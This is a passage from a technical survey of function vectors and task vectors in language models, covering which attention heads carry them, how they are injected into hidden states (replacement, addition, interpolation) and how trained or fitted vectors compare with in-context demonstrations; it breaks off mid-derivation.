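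They also inserted the query into an ordinary sentence and let GPT-J continue it. In this test they added the vector at the end of the sentence and at every token the model generated, so that the model could give answers longer than one token. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared among the first five generated tokens (ten for capitals), which is more lenient than the other tests. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced the antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without. With the vector, it gave the antonym 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for".

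The wording of the prompt still affects how well a vector works. The past-tense vector worked 67.2% of the time after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", but only 16.1% of the time after "When I think of x, I usually". The vectors can also have effects that weren't in the demonstrations. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J translates "link" as "lien" and then continues writing in French, although every demonstration translated a single word. Perhaps the vector represents something like "continue in French" as much as "translate this word", and the two are hard to tell apart when the answer is one word long.

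### Whether the vector is just a list of likely outputs

Many of these results could be explained without any representation of a task. The vector for capitals might make the names of capitals more likely, while the country in the prompt determines which one the model produces. Vocabulary projection gives this explanation some support. GPT-J's capitals vector projects to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and its plurals vector projects to "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". But the English-to-French vector projects to fragments that make no sense.

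Todd and colleagues tested the idea by building new vectors from the words alone. They took the probabilities that the projection assigns to its top 100 tokens, and used optimisation to find a vector $\hat{v}$ whose projection matches them. They did the same for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The matches were close in both cases. They then used the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals, with these zero-shot accuracies:

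| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The middle column shows that a vector favouring the same top 100 words is nearly useless for antonyms, capitalising and translation. For capital cities it recovers a good part of the effect, so the sceptic is partly right about that task. The last column is harder to interpret, because GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and matching 50,000 probabilities fixes nearly everything about such a vector except its length. The optimisation may therefore have found the original vector again, so the 42.0% for translation does not show that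 a list of words is enough.

The words the vector promotes also depend on the query. For "South Africa", the capitals vector raises the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, but that of "London" by only 1.3. For "wolf", GPT-J gets the French word wrong, but the vector still raises the log-probability of the start of "loup" by 6.3, which an accuracy score does not reflect.

The vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is added, and falls to almost nothing about two-thirds of the way up the stack. A vector that merely boosted certain words should work at least as well near the top as lower down, because everything added to a hidden state stays in the running sum up to the output. Later layers must therefore be using the vector to compute something.

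Todd and colleagues also rule out an even simpler account, in which the vector is a fixed step from one word's representation to another's. Suppose that adding $v$ to the vector $w$ for "big" gave the vector $w'$ for "small". "Big" is also the antonym of "small", so

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w$$

Together these give $2v = 0$, so the two words would have the same vector. The same reasoning applies to any cyclic task, such as naming the next day of the week, where seven steps lead back to the start. Yet one "next item" vector makes GPT-J follow "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". Adding the vector cannot produce these answers by itself, but the later layers may well compute them.

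### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Some tasks ask for an item from the list, and others ask for an item after some change, such as the capital of the first country. They built a vector for the capital of the last country without any demonstrations of that task:

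$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

Subtracting "copy the first item" should remove both "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". The scores below are accuracies on all queries, including those that the model gets wrong with demonstrations:

| Task | Model | Ten demonstrations | Vector from demonstrations | Vector from the sum |
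|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of last country | GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Last word into French | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In GPT-J, the sum for capitals performs almost twice as well as ten demonstrations. The vectors could hardly achieve this if they encoded only lists of likely outputs, because adding and subtracting such lists would leave just a general preference for capitals. With five countries in the prompt, picking one of their capitals at random would be right about one time in five.

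But the sums are unreliable. The sum for capitals performs much worse than the demonstrations in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the sum for French fails in all three models. Across the eight tasks tested in GPT-J, the sum beats the demonstrations on three and the directly extracted vector on seven. Todd and colleagues suggest that summing works when one mechanism selects a word and another transforms it. This would explain the successes, but not why French is so much harder than capitals.

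### Choosing the heads differently

Most later work still sums head outputs but changes how the heads are picked or used. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses the original ranking but builds a vector from a single prompt to study what each demonstration contributes. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) scores heads by how much they help in zero-shot prompts instead of shuffled ones. This matches the setting in which people use the vector, but it may also give high scores to heads that convey only what kind of word to output.

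Another option is to select heads by the size of their outputs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reproduced the original selection in Gemma-2-2B and compared it with one based on the size of each head's output after subtracting a baseline. The top-ten lists with and without the subtraction shared only five or six heads. Without it, the list filled up with heads whose outputs are large for unrelated reasons, and the resulting vector for capitals never worked. In the same experiments, injecting the heads' outputs separately scored 0.570 on average, compared with 0.442 for summing them into one vector. Todd and colleagues had earlier tried adding each head's average output at its own layer in GPT-J, and found little difference from summing on most tasks. Summing may therefore reduce accuracy in some models, but it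 gives a single portable vector.

The best heads may also depend on the kind of task. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide in-context learning into recognising the set of possible labels and matching the input to the right one. They score a head for recognition by how much of its output lies in the space spanned by the labels' output vectors, and for matching by how strongly it favours the right label over the others within that space. Vectors built from recognition heads raised zero-shot classification to the level of in-context learning, while vectors built from matching heads improved it less. Vectors from matching heads worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review.

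Some heads that respond to the demonstrations push the model away from the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models prompts in which a hidden rule labels pairs of digits A or B, such as A if their sum exceeds 7. Some of the heads that reacted to the labels supported the correct answer, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, suppressed it. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type, from a baseline of only 55–61%.

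These cancellers probably don't make up much of a standard function vector, because the original ranking favours heads with a positive average effect, and Wang selected heads by a different test. But a head's role can change with the task. One group of cancellers for the number rules helped produce correct antonyms. A fixed set of heads for all tasks could include some that hurt performance on a particular task, even though Todd and colleagues found that the strongest heads in GPT-J were fairly consistent across tasks.

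### Function-vector heads or induction heads

Before 2023, the leading explanation of in-context learning involved a different kind of head, the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. If a text has already mentioned Harry Potter, the head attends to "Potter" at the next "Harry" and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented these heads as the main source of in-context learning. In a prompt with demonstrations, an induction head at the last arrow would attend to the outputs after the earlier arrows.

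The top function-vector heads in GPT-J do the same. Todd and colleagues ran the standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated sequences of random tokens, and only three of the ten scored high. Copying also cannot explain how a model answers "Yellow" when that word is not in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both measures and took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still correlated, and heads in one group usually rank in about the top tenth on the other measure.

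Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Disabling induction heads still lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads. But some induction heads were also among the top function-vector heads. When these were left intact, disabling the other induction heads lowered accuracy no more than disabling random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling only the function-vector heads that were not induction heads still lowered accuracy a great deal.

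Much of the disagreement with the earlier view comes from what people measured. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. By that measure, induction heads do matter more in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrinks as models grow. Oddly, the paper also reports that removing most other heads raises the score, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

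The comparison also favors the function-vector heads. A head's function-vector score measures its effect on correct answers after demonstrations, so it is unsurprising that disabling the top scorers lowers accuracy, even on tasks not used for scoring. An induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Disabling the induction heads while sparing any that are also function-vector heads leaves out the ones already known to help. The experiment does show that token-copying by itself contributes little to these tasks in larger models, but some heads that copy tokens may still be important because of what else they do.

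Yang, Cho and Inoue give induction heads a larger role. In their classification tests, disabling the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and disabling induction heads had a similar effect. The two groups overlap strongly. This fits with the plain version of Yin and Steinhardt's experiment, in which induction heads also mattered. Copying is also more useful in classification than for antonyms or capitals, because the right label is usually somewhere in the prompt.

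Yin and Steinhardt found that, when Pythia models are trained, induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

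Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether function-vector heads need induction heads in order to develop. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and excluded from the training loss any token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier repeat, which was 31.7% of the tokens. Compared with an ordinary model trained on the same data, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower, and only one of its 128 heads had a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, the two models scored about the same, at 19.5% and 20.6%. When the demonstrations never contained the right answer, the model with less copying scored higher, at 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed and still mattered. The models were small, their accuracies were low and some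 induction remained, but a strong set of induction heads does not seem to be a precondition.

Recent work also makes the distinction between the two kinds less clear. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that pair classes with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the hidden state of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the matching labels. Gao and Gao describe these upper-layer heads as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token.

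No single head adds more than 0.2 to the log-odds of the right label, so a lead of 1.3 takes at least seven heads, and amplifying a few cannot make up for the rest. Ten heads may be enough to get GPT-J to produce antonyms, which it can already do. But for labels invented in the prompt, the model has to retrieve the pairing from the demonstrations' hidden states, and a zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations.

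## Replacing a hidden state or adding to it

A zero-shot prompt contains a query but no demonstrations. The way the experimenter inserts the task vector determines how much of the model's processing of that query is kept. Hendel and colleagues replace the last token's hidden state with the vector, while Todd and colleagues add the vector to it. Other methods mix the old state and the vector in set proportions.

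### The three rules

Let $h$ be the existing hidden state, $v$ the task vector, and $h'$ the state that the later layers receive. *Replacement* discards the old state:

$$h' = v$$

*Addition* keeps the old state and adds the vector with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

*Interpolation* takes a weighted average, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$h' = (1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma v$$

Papers use the terms "replacement" and "addition" inconsistently. *Beyond Plain Demos* calls interpolation additive and treats replacement as the case $\gamma = 1$. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes Hendel and colleagues' method as adding the difference $h_{\text{ICL}} - h$, where $h_{\text{ICL}}$ comes from a prompt with demonstrations. But this is replacement, because $h + (h_{\text{ICL}} - h) = h_{\text{ICL}}$. One has to check the formula to know which rule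 a paper used.

Interpolation and addition are close relatives. For any $\gamma$ below 1,

$$(1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma v = (1-\gamma)\left(h + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,v\right)$$

so interpolation is addition with strength $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, followed by multiplying the whole state by $1-\gamma$. A $\gamma$ of one half corresponds to a strength of 1, two thirds to a strength of 2, and 0.9 to a strength of 9. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the corresponding strength grows without limit while the rescaling keeps the result at an ordinary length. Replacement is what remains in that limit.

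For example, the vectors $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 3)$ both have length 3.2 and lie at 18 and 72 degrees from the horizontal axis.

| Rule | Result | Length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | (1, 3) | 3.2 | 72° |
| Addition, $\alpha = 1$ | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 45° |
| Interpolation, $\gamma = 1/2$ | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 45° |
| Addition, $\alpha = 2$ | (5, 7) | 8.6 | 54° |
| Interpolation, $\gamma = 2/3$ | (1.67, 2.33) | 2.9 | 54° |

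In a model whose blocks rescale their inputs to a standard size, the first block after the injection returns the same output for (4, 4) and (2, 2). The model then adds that output to the unscaled state. If the output is (0, 2), the states become (4, 6) and (2, 4), at 56 and 63 degrees, and the next block receives different inputs. The shorter state has turned further, so later layers have more influence after interpolation than after addition of the matching strength.

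In real models, adding a task vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$ can considerably reduce how far later updates turn the hidden state. If $h$ and $v$ point in roughly the same direction and have similar lengths, $h + 2v$ is about three times as long as $h$, so each later update turns it about a third as far as it would have turned $h$.

### What each rule keeps of the query

If the query is Corn, replacing the arrow's hidden state in a middle layer removes all the information about corn it held. The model can still answer because later layers can read Corn's own hidden states. But a fact about the query is lost if only a lower layer moves it to the arrow. Replacing the state in a higher layer leaves fewer attention heads to look up the query again.

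But replacement also removes any tendency towards a wrong answer, such as Llama 2's tendency to follow "France →" with "Italy". Addition keeps both the useful information and this tendency, so the vector has to be strong enough to outweigh the tendency. Interpolation keeps a fraction $1-\gamma$ of each.

It also matters what the vector is. If $v$ is a whole hidden state, it includes a great deal that any arrow's state would include, and addition puts this into the sum a second time. If $v$ is the average difference between states with and without demonstrations, as in the method of Horiba and colleagues, most of that common part cancels. Write $m_S$ for the average state with demonstrations and $m_0$ for the average without. Then

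$$h + (m_S - m_0) = m_S + (h - m_0)$$

The result is the average state that demonstrations produce, plus whatever distinguishes this query from the average query. Replacing the hidden state with $m_S$ would drop the second term.

### At the final layer

The case after the last block is simple enough to work out exactly. The results below are derived from the formulas, not from experiments, and assume the same vector is used for every query.

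Replacing the hidden state $h$ with the task vector $v$ changes the next-token probabilities from $\mathrm{softmax}(W h)$ to $\mathrm{softmax}(W v)$, which doesn't depend on the query. The model therefore gives the same answer to every query, and gets 50% right on a test with two equally common classes.

The restriction holds only for the first token of the answer. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) prove in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* that a change after the last block can affect only that first prediction, as long as the stored attention keys and values stay the same. For the second token, the model attends to the query again through those keys and values, but the first token is already fixed.

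Addition at the final layer does keep the query, but it cannot change how the model tells one query from another. Let $w_c$ be the row of $W$ for class $c$. Ignoring the final normalisation for the moment, the score of that class becomes

$$w_c \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w_c \cdot h + \alpha\, w_c \cdot v$$

The second term does not contain $h$, so each class's score shifts by the same amount for every query. With two classes, the model answers "positive" when

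$$(w_{+} - w_{-}) \cdot h > -\alpha\,(w_{+} - w_{-}) \cdot v$$

The left side is the margin by which the plain zero-shot run favours "positive". The right side is a constant, which was zero before the injection. So the vector moves the threshold and does nothing else. Here is an example with invented margins and a shift of $-1$:

| Review | Margin, zero-shot | Margin after addition |
|---|---|---|
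| Enthusiastic | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mildly favourable | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Mildly unfavourable | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Scathing | −0.3 | −1.3 |

The zero-shot run misclassifies the third review as positive, and the shift corrects the error. But if the third review had started at 1.4, above the second, no fixed vector could classify all four correctly, because every shift keeps the reviews in the same order. The vector multiplies the odds between two classes by the same factor for every query, as a change in the assumed base rates would.

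Changing the threshold can still raise accuracy a lot. The shift applies to the whole vocabulary, so it can also raise the scores of both labels in a model that would otherwise begin its answer with an irrelevant word. The model then outputs whichever label its zero-shot state already favoured, unless the new threshold changes the result.

Most models normalise the final state before applying $W$. If this step divides by the state's length, it can't change which of the two classes has the higher score, so the threshold on the unnormalised margins is still the same for all queries. But the zero-shot scores have already been divided by the length of $h$, which varies. The threshold on those scores therefore differs somewhat from query to query, and a few queries may change order.

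At the final layer, interpolating a vector is also equivalent to adding it at the matching strength. The two resulting states differ only in length, which the normalisation removes, and no later block adds anything to them. Interpolating a fixed vector at this layer therefore also amounts to a change of threshold. The vector has to depend on the query to avoid this limitation, and Kwon and colleagues, who add theirs at the final layer, compute a new one for each query.

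The derivation no longer holds in the middle layers, because the effect of $v$ on later layers can depend on the query. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained vectors for sentiment classification in Llama-3.1-8B and fitted a single matrix that predicts how an injected vector changes the final states, regardless of the query. They used this matrix to build a new vector that would raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative". At most layers, it worked about as well as the trained vector. So on this task, much of the benefit seems to come from getting the model to answer with one of the labels rather than something else, and the later layers pass the vector on almost linearly.

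This probably does not apply to tasks with many possible answers. Todd and colleagues' capitals vector, for example, made the right capital more likely than others, which suggests that the later layers combine the vector with the query.

### Layer, token and strength

After picking a rule, an experimenter must still decide where to apply it and how strongly. In theory, intervening earlier is more powerful. Ding and colleagues point out that a change to the input embeddings can act through every block, while a change at a middle layer can act only through the blocks above it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a small change to all the prompt's hidden states at one layer has an exact equivalent at any earlier layer. But the equivalent differs for each prompt, so the proof guarantees nothing about a single vector that has to work for every query.

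The number of tokens and layers interacts with the rule. Yang, Cho and colleagues tested two kinds of extracted vector in Llama-3.1-8B, on three word tasks and four classification tasks. For one, they overwrote hidden states with those from a prompt with demonstrations and a different query. For the other, they added function vectors. These are the average accuracies:

| Where the vector goes | Overwriting the state | Adding a function vector |
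|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% |

The algebra explains much of this table. Accuracy falls much further when the last five tokens are overwritten than when the vector is added to them, because overwriting often erases part of the query and addition leaves it in place. Repeatedly overwriting the last token deletes what the model has computed there since the previous injection, so only the last few layers are left to look up the query. When a copy is added at every fourth layer, the copies accumulate because each layer adds to a running sum, and the effective strength ends up several times higher than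 intended.

The last row fits too. Eight demonstrations alone give slightly under 80%. Overwriting discards the information from them in the last token's hidden state and lowers the score by more than 20 points, while addition lowers it by about five.

These explanations are inferences from the formulas, and the two columns differ in the vector as well as the rule. They do explain why a method that intervenes at many tokens nearly always adds to the hidden state. One exception is a variant by Dong and colleagues for prompts that contain demonstrations, which replaces the state at each arrow with a separate vector. This doesn't overwrite the query's states, because none of the arrows is part of the query.

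Spreading the injection across layers and tokens can help if its strength is tuned. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) inject vectors at every layer and every token, with strengths fitted separately for each layer. On nine classification tasks in Llama 2 7B, this gave 75.1% accuracy, close to the 76.4% for ordinary demonstrations. Injecting only at the last token gave 66.8%, and only at the first token 62.1%. Injecting only in the middle third of the layers gave 64.1%, and only in the early third 58.2%, which is no better than zero-shot.

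Increasing the strength $\alpha$ usually improves performance on the task up to a point, but harms performance on everything else. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ELICIT*, measured both effects in Llama-3-8B. As they increased $\alpha$, average accuracy on 20 tasks rose, but the model became worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. This side effect matters little if the vector is inserted only for queries that belong to the task, but it matters more in a system like theirs, which stores a library of task vectors and decides automatically when to use one.

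### In-context vectors

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that adds a vector at all layers and all tokens, and called the result an *in-context vector*. It belongs to the family of steering vectors but starts from demonstrations. Take the task of rewriting rude sentences politely:

1. Collect a few pairs of texts, each with a rude sentence and its polite version. The original method used five pairs.
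2. Run the model on the two texts of each pair separately and record the activations at every layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the rude text from those for the polite one.
4. Find the main direction that these differences share, using principal component analysis. This gives a vector for each layer.
5. When a new query comes in, add the vector for each layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden state of every token.

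This procedure uses no pseudo sample or separator token. The subtraction removes much of what the two texts share, including their subject, and leaves a direction from rude to polite. The method then shifts every token's hidden state in that direction. This probably suits a change of style better than a task like naming capitals, which needs a different answer for each input.

Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared in-context vectors with function vectors in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, mostly using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. They used four "functional" tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capital cities) and two "behavioural" tasks (making toxic sentences harmless and turning negative reviews into positive text). They added function vectors at layer 11, about a third of the way up the model, and in-context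 vectors at every layer.

Function vectors performed best on all four functional tasks. On capitalisation, they scored 97.1%, compared with a baseline of 28.8%. In-context vectors at first scored only 25.9%, but rose to 66.5% when Brumley and colleagues changed the contrast pairs. In the new pairs, both texts contained the same question, but one answered it with a random string and the other answered it correctly. The choice of contrast pairs therefore made a large difference, even with the same model, task and injection rule.

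The order was reversed on the behavioural tasks. With the question-and-answer pairs, in-context vectors raised the share of harmless outputs from 67.2% to 96.2% and the share of positive outputs from 23.8% to 86.5%. Function vectors lowered both shares, to 40.5% and 15.4%.

But some of those successes are meaningless text that a toxicity classifier still counts as non-toxic. Given one rude sentence, the steered model just repeated "A:". Brumley and colleagues measured the variety of two- and three-word sequences, which is lower in repetitive text. In the sentiment task this measure fell from 3.52 to 2.37, and they excluded outputs below 2.0 from the scoring. Pairs in Liu and colleagues' original format gave much more fluent text, with somewhat weaker steering.

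Function vectors and in-context vectors are both added to the hidden state, so the injection rule cannot fully explain the split. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors do well on tasks for which a few attention heads have a large indirect effect, such as naming capital cities, and badly on tasks for which no small set of heads does, such as detoxification. Where the vectors are added also matters. Adding function vectors at two middle layers improved behavioural performance by up to 21.4%, but no other location improved performance on the functional tasks. In-context vectors performed worse whenever they were added to fewer layers.

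Brumley and colleagues tuned the number of demonstrations and the injection strength for in-context vectors, but not for function vectors, which produced incoherent text when they varied the strength. This favoured in-context vectors, so the function vectors' lead on the functional tasks is more convincing.

Li and colleagues' classification results show a similar split, this time between in-context vectors and replacement. In Llama 2 7B, replacement with task vectors in Hendel and colleagues' style averaged 66.2% over the nine tasks, and an adapted version of in-context vectors averaged 64.4%. Replacement did better on five tasks, including sorting texts into 14 topics (89.5% against 73.6%). In-context vectors did better on the other four, which are the only tasks about sentiment or emotion. Some of those four margins are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the pattern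 fits the idea that a single direction suits sentiment but not a choice among 14 topics.

### Why the 2023 figures do not settle the matter

The original papers' results for the two rules are not directly comparable. Replacement kept 80–90% of in-context accuracy, and adding a function vector recovered 57.5% in GPT-J, but GPT-J is the only model that the two papers share, and they use different tasks and choose the layer differently. They also score the results differently. Hendel and colleagues count all test queries, so a vector can score higher than the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues leave out the queries that the model gets wrong with ten demonstrations, so the demonstrations score 100% by definition and no vector can score higher.

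Later papers have run both methods on the same model and tasks, but their results disagree. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that the two scored about the same in Llama-3.1-8B, at 37.8% and 37.3%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, used the same model on 57 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection and got 59.1% for task vectors but 33.2% for function vectors. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of replacing a hidden state rather than adding to it, because the methods also insert different things. Task vectors are whole hidden states, while function vectors are sums of head outputs.

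### Comparisons that hold the vector fixed

*ELICIT* comes closest to a clean test of replacement against addition. Wang and colleagues extracted whole hidden states from prompts with 16 demonstrations and inserted the same vectors both ways, trying various strengths for addition. They preferred $h + 2v$, which gave the best combination of task accuracy and ordinary language modelling in Llama-3-8B, and they saw similar trends in their other models.

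By the identity above, $h + 2v$ points in the same direction as an interpolation with $\gamma = 2/3$. The winning rule therefore gives the vector twice the weight of the old state, which brings it partway to replacement. This may also partly explain why Todd and colleagues got so little from adding an average state with a strength of 1. However, addition had more chances to do well than replacement, because it has a strength that can be tuned.

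Li and colleagues compared three formulas within their own method. They do not change the hidden state directly. They change the output $a$ of each attention and feed-forward block before the model adds it to the running sum. The vector $v$ is the average output of the same block over the demonstrations. They fitted the coefficients on those demonstrations in each case, with these results:

| Formula | Average accuracy |
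|---|---|
| No injection | 58.1% |
| $a + \lambda v$, with $\lambda > 0$ | 63.6% |
| $\beta\,\big((1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda v\big)$, with $\beta > 0$ | 71.4% |
| $\beta a + \lambda v$, no restrictions | 75.1% |

Pure addition does worst here, and Li and colleagues conclude that being able to remove information matters as well as being able to add it. The result supports this, since only the first formula always keeps $a$ at full strength. The gap between the last two formulas is harder to interpret. If $\lambda$ is free in the second formula, its coefficients can already be negative, and it excludes only mixes whose coefficients sum to zero or less. Some of the difference may come from how easily the fitting procedure finds good values.

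The ranking may not apply to whole hidden states. Scaling a block's output changes how far that block rotates the state, which differs from scaling the state itself. When Li and colleagues applied their method to hidden states instead, accuracy was 56.8%, slightly below zero-shot.

Park and colleagues interpolate at a finer level, for each attention head separately, which they call *soft injection*. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they take the average output $t_{\ell j}$ at the last token over 50 prompts with ten demonstrations each. At the last token of a zero-shot prompt, they then change the head's output $o_{\ell j}$ to

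$$o'_{\ell j} = (1-\gamma_{\ell j})\,o_{\ell j} + \gamma_{\ell j}\,t_{\ell j}$$

Each head has its own $\gamma_{\ell j}$ between 0 and 1. Each value starts at 0.5, and 400 steps of gradient descent on labelled examples adjust it while the model and the averages stay fixed. Llama-3.1-8B requires learning 1,024 of these values per task. On the 57 tasks, soft injection reached 90.0%, compared with 76.8% for ten demonstrations and 9.9% for zero-shot.

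Most of the fitted values ended up near 0 or 1. This allowed Park and colleagues to compare soft and hard injection with the same averages, by fully replacing the output of every head above 0.5 and leaving the others alone:

| Benchmark | Soft injection | Hard replacement, selected heads | Hard replacement, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 function-vector tasks | 90.0% | 88.9% | 3.7% |
| ANLI (logical inference between sentences) | 47.3% | 46.9% | 0.0% |
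| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge and reasoning) | 38.8% | 37.8% | 7.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 13.7% |

Hard replacement scores between 0.4 and 2.3 points lower than mixing. Replacing the wrong heads is far more harmful, and on three of the four benchmarks it scores lower than no injection, even though the inserted values come from the same prompts. So once the right heads are chosen, it matters little whether their values are mixed or replaced.

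Replacing a head's output disrupts the computation much less than replacing a hidden state, because the running sum still holds everything that the earlier layers and the other heads contributed. The choice of injection rule can therefore still matter for whole states. For instance, on transcripts from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, *Beyond Plain Demos* reports better accuracy from replacement than from interpolation when both are applied at the final layer.

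The right heads also depend on the task. Park and colleagues asked for the only adjective in a list of five words and always inserted the averages for that task. Accuracy was 94.3% with the heads selected for that task, but 4.8% with the heads selected for finding the only verb. Related tasks can share heads, however. English-to-French translation worked about as well with the heads selected for English-to-German (80.7%) as with its own (81.2%).

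## Vectors fitted or trained to imitate the demonstrations

An experimenter who reads a task vector out of a model's activations can choose the layer, the heads and the injection strength, but has little else to adjust if the vector is a poor substitute for the demonstrations. The alternative is to decide first what the vector should achieve, and then compute the one that comes closest.

Some researchers fit the vector so that the model behaves as it would with the demonstrations in the prompt. Others train it so that the model answers correctly, regardless of how it would answer with the demonstrations. Three papers use the abbreviation LTV for different methods: the Linear Task Vector, the Learned Task Vector and the Learnable Task Vector.

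### Measuring the imitation

Accuracy is the usual yardstick for task vectors. Kwon and colleagues object that it shows which method did better but gives little idea why, or how to improve it. If a vector really stands in for the demonstrations $S$, the model should give the same probabilities with the vector as with the demonstrations. They measure the shortfall as

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, S)\,\big\|\,P_{\mathrm{tv}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

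NTP stands for next-token probability. $P_{\mathrm{icl}}$ is the model's distribution over the task's labels when it has the demonstrations, $P_{\mathrm{tv}}$ is its distribution when it has the vector instead, and the expectation is over queries $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.9 with the demonstrations, 0.8 with one vector and 0.55 with another. Both vectors produce the right answer, so their accuracy is the same, but their divergences are 0.04 and 0.29. Computing $d_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ also requires no labels for the test queries.

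Kwon and colleagues compared $d_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ with accuracy for function vectors, Hendel-style task vectors, implicit in-context learning and state vectors (which insert attention outputs from the lower layers). They used four classification benchmarks, two models and 20 random draws of 30 demonstrations. Lower divergence consistently went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations had an absolute value above 0.6.

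These correlations hold within each method, across draws of demonstrations, so they don't directly show that $d_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ ranks different methods correctly. Also, Llama-3.1-8B gets between 87% and 98% right on the four benchmarks with demonstrations in context, so imitating the demonstrations is nearly the same as giving the right answer. The two goals differ on tasks where the demonstrations mislead the model.

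### Deriving the Linear Task Vector

Kwon and colleagues add their vector at the final layer, so the patched state is $h_{\mathrm{zs}} + v$, where $h_{\mathrm{zs}}$ is the last token's zero-shot state. The perfect vector for a given query is then $h_{\mathrm{icl}} - h_{\mathrm{zs}}$, where $h_{\mathrm{icl}}$ is the same token's final state with demonstrations in the prompt. Computing this difference exactly would require running the model on the demonstrations again, which the vector is meant to avoid, so the method has to predict it from the zero-shot state alone.

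Minimising $d_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ directly would require gradient descent. They minimise the squared distance between the two states instead, and prove that

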